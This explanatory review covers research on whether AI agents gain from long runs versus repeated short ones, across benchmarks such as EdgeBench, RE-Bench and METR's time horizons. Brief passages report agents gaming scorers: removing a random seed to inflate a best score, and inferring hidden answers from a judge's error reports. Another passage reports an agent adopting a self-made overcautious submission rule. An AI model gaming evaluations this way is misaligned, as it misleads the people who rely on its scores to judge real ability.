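Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared a team of agents with independent runs and with one long run. They used two puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to work out each game's rules by playing. Five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents working as a team solved one game in 65% of trials. Five independent agents never solved it, and neither did one agent with five times the usual number of moves. On the other game, the team succeeded in 15% of trials, the best of five independent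 agents in about 8%, and the single long run in none. Park and colleagues chose these games because teams did well on them, so the size of the team's lead is not typical.

The team also lost its lead when the budget was small. When its five agents had to share the moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent on both games. Agents in a team spend part of their effort on coordination, much as short runs spend part of their time on set-up, and each agent needs enough left over to discover something worth sharing.

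One of their packing runs shows how a team can build on a failed attempt. The first agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and the score hardly moved for half an hour. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code, and raised the score from about 0.80 to over 0.90. A third gave extra credit for touching the walls of the box, and with further refinements the run reached 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single runs. If the agents had worked independently, the others would not have seen the first agent's idea.

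Teams also need a way to tell which findings are good. Park and colleagues found that a team of two agents did no better than two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench, where agents get no reliable measure of partial progress.

### Keeping what an agent learned on earlier tasks

An agent can carry its work from one task to the next instead of from one run to another. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of related machine learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on several road networks. In one version, the agent kept its files and conversation throughout the series, and in the other it started every task with nothing. Each task had a 30-minute limit.

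Keeping state gave agents a large early lead, but most of it was gone by the end. Averaged over the five agents, the lead in best score so far was 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, 15.7 at the halfway point, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. Much of the early lead came from getting started faster. Kimi K3 needed 9.5 minutes to reach its first valid solution with kept state and 18.7 without, and an agent scores zero until it has a valid solution. Once agents had a first solution, they improved it no more with kept state than without.

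Four of the five agents had final scores between 0.9 points lower and 0.4 points higher when they kept state, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher.

Qin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task, running it three times at each limit with GPT-5.6 Sol on one series of classification tasks. As the limit rose, the advantage of kept state shrank in the final score but grew in the first solution, perhaps because the agent had learned more from longer earlier tasks. This fits the idea that kept state mostly saves set-up time, which matters less when an agent starting fresh has plenty of time to catch up. But the experiment covers only one model on one kind of task, and even the longest limit is much shorter than the runs on most research benchmarks.

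Notes from earlier work can also narrow the search. In one forecasting task, Sonnet received notes from work on very similar data. It had a valid model after 9 minutes but stayed with the type of model the notes recommended, and its final error was 0.588. With notes from unrelated tasks, it took 21 minutes to get a valid model, but it explored more widely and ended with an error of 0.543.

Claude Opus 5 became too cautious after missing a deadline without submitting anything. It wrote itself a rule to submit something within the first three minutes. On a later task it followed the rule, made only two valid submissions and scored 0.978, while a fresh agent without the rule made eight valid submissions and scored 0.998. Other jobs on the same machine may have slowed some of these runs, but the agent's own notes clearly show the change in behaviour.

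## What a win for short runs says about long-horizon ability

When several short runs beat one long run on the same total budget, it is tempting to conclude that the agent cannot use a long period productively. That goes well beyond the result, which only compares two ways of spending the budget. The conclusion follows only if five other things are true:

- the long run kept working for the whole of its time;
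- it lost because its progress stopped, not because scores vary between runs;
- the task rewards sustained work;
- the best score is the one that matters, and someone can tell which run achieved it;
- the result still holds for current models.

### Whether the long run used its time

If an agent quits after two of its eight hours, the result doesn't show what it could have done in the other six. Most recorded runs on AutoLab and FrontierSWE ended early, and similar runs that continued kept improving. Zheng and colleagues found that models that used a smaller share of their time tended to gain more from restarting, with rank correlations of −0.71 on AutoLab and −0.93 on FrontierSWE. On these benchmarks, a win for repeated runs partly reflects how early agents stop.

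A harness can keep an agent from stopping early, but how it does so can also change the score. *EdgeBench* compares three harnesses on 14 tasks over 12 hours. The standard one sends the agent back to work whenever it tries to finish. In the second, the agent also sets itself a goal at the start and keeps it active until it has validated the result. The third starts a new conversation at least every two hours, with the same files and a written progress log. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 points with the standard harness, 31.8 with the goal and 27.6 with new conversations. GPT-5.5's averages hardly changed, at 42.6, 43.1 and 43.4. Service failures left some of the GPT-5.4 averages with fewer than three runs, so the size of its gain is uncertain. Still, a model that does poorly on a long run in one harness may do better in another.

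### Steady progress can still lose

Suppose an agent needs one hour in every run to produce its first solution, which scores 42 points on average. The score then rises by 1.5 points per hour until the run ends. Some runs start with a better approach than others, and the resulting differences in score, which have a standard deviation of 10 points, last for the whole run.

A run averages 43.5 points after two hours and 52.5 after eight. The best of four 2-hour runs averages 43.5 + 10.3 = 53.8, so the short runs win. Yet no run stalled, and each 8-hour run gained nine points after its second hour.

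Changing either the spread or the total budget can reverse the result, even though the agent's hourly progress stays the same:

| Standard deviation | Total budget | 8-hour runs | 2-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 hours | 52.5 (one run) | 53.8 (best of four) |
| 5 points | 8 hours | 52.5 (one run) | 48.6 (best of four) |
| 10 points | 32 hours | 62.8 (best of four) | 61.2 (best of sixteen) |

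Short runs stop winning when this agent has a larger budget, so their win at a smaller budget doesn't show that it can't use long periods. A mixed schedule shows the value of the agent's later hours more directly. With an eight-hour budget, the harness could start four runs, stop three of them after an hour and let the leader continue for another four hours. The leader would average 58.3 points, more than either the single long run or the four short ones.

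Progress sometimes nearly stops. On the network-labelling task described earlier, Qwen3.8-27B gained only 0.7 points in the second half of its 12-hour runs, even though the harness kept it working. The inference is reasonable for that model and task.

Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, tested for slowing progress in a different way. Imagine an agent that learns nothing, produces independent solutions at a constant rate and keeps the best. If one run has produced *a* solutions and another *b*, the first run wins with probability

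$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

because each solution is equally likely to be the best of them all. A run should therefore beat a separate run half as long two thirds of the time. If it wins less often, the extra time is worth less than repeated sampling would be.

They applied this to a two-week programming contest from 2022, in which contestants draw rectangles on a grid to collect points. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had five 24-hour runs, and the harness resumed the same session if an agent stopped. Both models improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day their progress was slower than repeated sampling would predict. The top human contestants kept improving for days and finished well ahead. Zheng and colleagues report that later work by the same group also finds that the gains from continuing a long session eventually fall below those from independent sampling.

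This is some of the best evidence for the inference, because unused time can't explain it. But it comes from one contest, and the human group consists of people with high final scores, which favours those who improved late. In the same contest, Cai and colleagues' fork-and-flush schedule more than doubled the average score of single runs, so part of the plateau may come from how the harness uses the model.

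A win rate below two thirds doesn't prove that progress has stopped, either. In the invented example, a 4-hour run beats a separate 2-hour run only 58% of the time, because the differences between starting approaches are large compared with two hours of progress.

### What the task and the score reward

Some tasks take many hours without requiring sustained work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could easily share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has been tried.

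If a long run loses to short runs on a task where lucky guesses can score well, the loss is weak evidence of poor long-horizon ability. METR dropped one RE-Bench task from later reports because lucky guesses did so well on it. On Infrathon, the long run was far ahead only on tasks that involved a whole system. A loss on those tasks would have been much stronger evidence against the agent's long-horizon ability.

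The best score also isn't always the right measure. Someone who wants one fast program can discard the slow ones, but a program that will play many games needs a good average. While developing EdgeBench, the ByteDance team gave an agent the task of writing a program to play NetHack, a dungeon game. The agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results improved its chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. (The team revised or excluded the tasks where it found such problems.)

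Even when only the best result matters, it still has to be identified. In the recent MLE-bench comparison, the harness often failed to do this with the shorter runs.

### Older results and newer models

On RE-Bench, sixteen fresh starts did much better than one 8-hour run, but that result comes from models released in 2024. In later tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the time, though the trend is uncertain with only six models.

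*More compute, more capability*, a summary of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models gain more from larger token budgets. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. As AISI points out, a larger budget can be used for one long attempt or several shorter ones, so this trend alone doesn't show that models have become better at long runs.

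The ByteDance team measured how much models improved in their first two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. That gain grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Results about run length can therefore go out of date quickly. However, faster progress in the first two hours helps both short and long runs, and could favour either.

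### When the long run wins

A win for the long run can also be misread, because the short runs may have been too short to finish anything. In *SEAR*, the robot study, Kimi K3 rarely submitted a program in its short attempts on the hardest tasks. Wang and colleagues averaged validation scores over all five groups of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.9 points from one long session, while the other four models gained between 14.5 and 31.9. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model whose average time to first success was shorter than a short attempt.

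Those larger gains show that the models needed more than 20 or 40 minutes, but not that they would keep improving for a whole day or that one three-hour session would beat three one-hour sessions.

In a long run, an agent can also learn about the scorer instead of the problem. On an early version of an EdgeBench task about fluid flowing past a cylinder, the judge reported the error on each hidden case. An agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from these errors. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165. Fresh runs would each have had to collect the errors again, so the long run had an advantage, but not one that would help with research.

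### Repetition as a way to use a long budget

Becker and his co-author (2026) raise a different objection to the inference. They agree that a single attempt on RE-Bench typically levels off. But they describe a scaffold that makes independent attempts in sequence and keeps the best. From the outside, this looks like a single system that works for eight hours and gets better results than it would in one. On this view, repeated sampling is one way of using a long budget, so its success can't show that the system is unable to use a long budget.

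In a July post on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) similarly treats best-of-*n* as one strategy a harness can use to get more out of a model. This makes sense if the goal is to measure how much someone can achieve with a given amount of money. A developer who wants the fastest possible program has no reason to care whether the improvement came from one attempt or sixteen.

Becker and his co-author acknowledge that the reply depends on the harness having access to a score. An agent investigating an open scientific question may finish with sixteen different answers and no way to rank them.

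A more basic objection is that the system's sixteenth attempt begins with no more knowledge of the task than its first. The system also can't solve a problem that requires more consecutive work than one attempt allows. Becker's argument therefore shows that a system can turn a long budget into better results, but not that the model inside it can build on several hours of its own work.

### What agents gain after hour six

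EdgeBench provides evidence on that second question. Its harness refuses early stops and resumes runs after crashes, and five models each had three 12-hour runs on every task. From the published curves for 51 of the tasks, Zheng and colleagues calculate that each model made 31% to 43% of its gain between hours two and twelve after hour six. The averages over all 134 tasks give slightly lower shares:

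| Model | Score at 2 hours | At 6 hours | At 12 hours | Share of the gain after hour six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 26% |

The later hours clearly helped, but they were less productive than the earlier ones. The last six hours made up 60% of the period and produced well under half of the gain.

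These shares don't show whether the later gains came from learning or luck, though. Under the normal model, an agent that made six independent 2-hour attempts and kept the best would get 33% of its gain after hour six, which is close to the figures for the real models.

The shape of the curves doesn't settle the matter either. The ByteDance team found that average scores closely follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, and they explain this with a model in which each solved part of a task helps unlock others. But a Weibull curve, which they associate with repeated independent attempts, fits almost as well, with a typical error of 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for their preferred curve.

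The direct comparison is more informative. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points with one 12-hour run and 36.1 with the best of six 2-hour runs. Both used 12 hours in total, so the extra 6.9 points must come from something the agent carried forward.

One GPT-5.5 run shows how an agent can build on its earlier work. Its task was to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. The agent made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. In the fifth hour, it improved its model of the two merging black holes, which raised the score from about 52 to 60. It then kept that model unchanged and spent most of the remaining time correcting the signal from one detector, which raised the score to 67. A new run would have had to rebuild the black-hole model before those corrections could bring the score to 67.

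Even so, the comparison covers one model, 17 tasks and one length of short run. Two 6-hour runs might have done better. Over all 134 tasks, Opus gained 12.3 points between hours two and twelve, but only 3.2 of those points came after hour six. Suppose its scores on each task have a standard deviation of 8 points at both lengths. In the normal model, the best of six 2-hour runs would then average 49.1, below the long run's 51.3, while the better of two 6-hour runs would average 52.6. This assumes that scores partway through 12-hour runs match those from shorter runs. So the same agent could appear able or unable to use 12 hours, depending on how long the short runs were.

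### Time horizon and productive running time

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and recorded how often AI models succeeded on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes, so it would be expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes.

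The time horizon measures how much consecutive human work the AI can replace. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, lists confusing this with how long an AI can work independently first among the measure's limitations. An agent's productive running time is instead how long a single run can continue before further hours add nothing worthwhile.

An agent can have a long time horizon and a short productive running time. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent might need only one hour to finish a task that takes a person eight, and have nothing left to improve. Giving it seven more hours would add nothing, but that wouldn't be a weakness in the agent.

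Conversely, an agent might keep making a program slightly faster for 12 hours and still fail most tasks that take a person two hours, because those require a skill it lacks. An agent that persists on a task with frequent feedback won't necessarily succeed on one without such feedback.

The two measures are still related. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to human task time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A budget that is too small therefore lowers the measured time horizon. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about two hours to 14. (AISI used the human time at which models succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard.)

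Extending the time horizon may take a lot more compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that the horizon will grow much less than proportionally with compute, even where solutions are easy to check. In its example, the horizon doubles each time compute increases eightfold.

Repeated runs can raise an agent's success rate only on tasks it sometimes completes. METR's GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts of the same kind would mostly help on the tasks with mixed results.

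METR's July post also describes an expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. The measure uses scores at many budgets, so it captures more about long runs than the time horizon does. But it depends on the people as well as the agent, so an agent that improves steadily all day could still fall behind an expert who improves faster.

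### Measurements that would separate the explanations

To find out why short runs won, a tester needs the average score at several run lengths, the spread of scores at each length, and the time agents spent working. Different explanations predict different combinations:

| Why the short runs won | Mean score as runs get longer | Spread between runs | Working time in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent quit early | levels off | any size above zero | well below the limit |
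| Progress stopped | levels off | any size above zero | close to the limit |
| Runs varied more than they improved | keeps rising | large compared with the rise | close to the limit |

More than one of these can be true at once. The mean scores should come from separate runs in which the agent knows its deadline, because an agent may pace itself differently when it has less time. Scores recorded during long runs are still useful for showing whether each run kept improving after its early hours.

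Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the budget used, the gain per unit of working time, whether the harness accepts an agent's decision to stop, and why each run ended. Time an agent spends asleep or repeating finished checks needs separate attention because a harness may count it as work.

The full-length runs also need repeating. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a single 8-hour run could easily score 10 points above or below its true average. Sixteen runs at two hours and sixteen at eight would measure the rise in the average with a standard error of 3.5 points. In the invented example, where the true rise is nine points, that would usually be enough to show that the agent kept improving. Settling which split is better would take hundreds of runs, because the best of four short runs leads by only 1.3 points.
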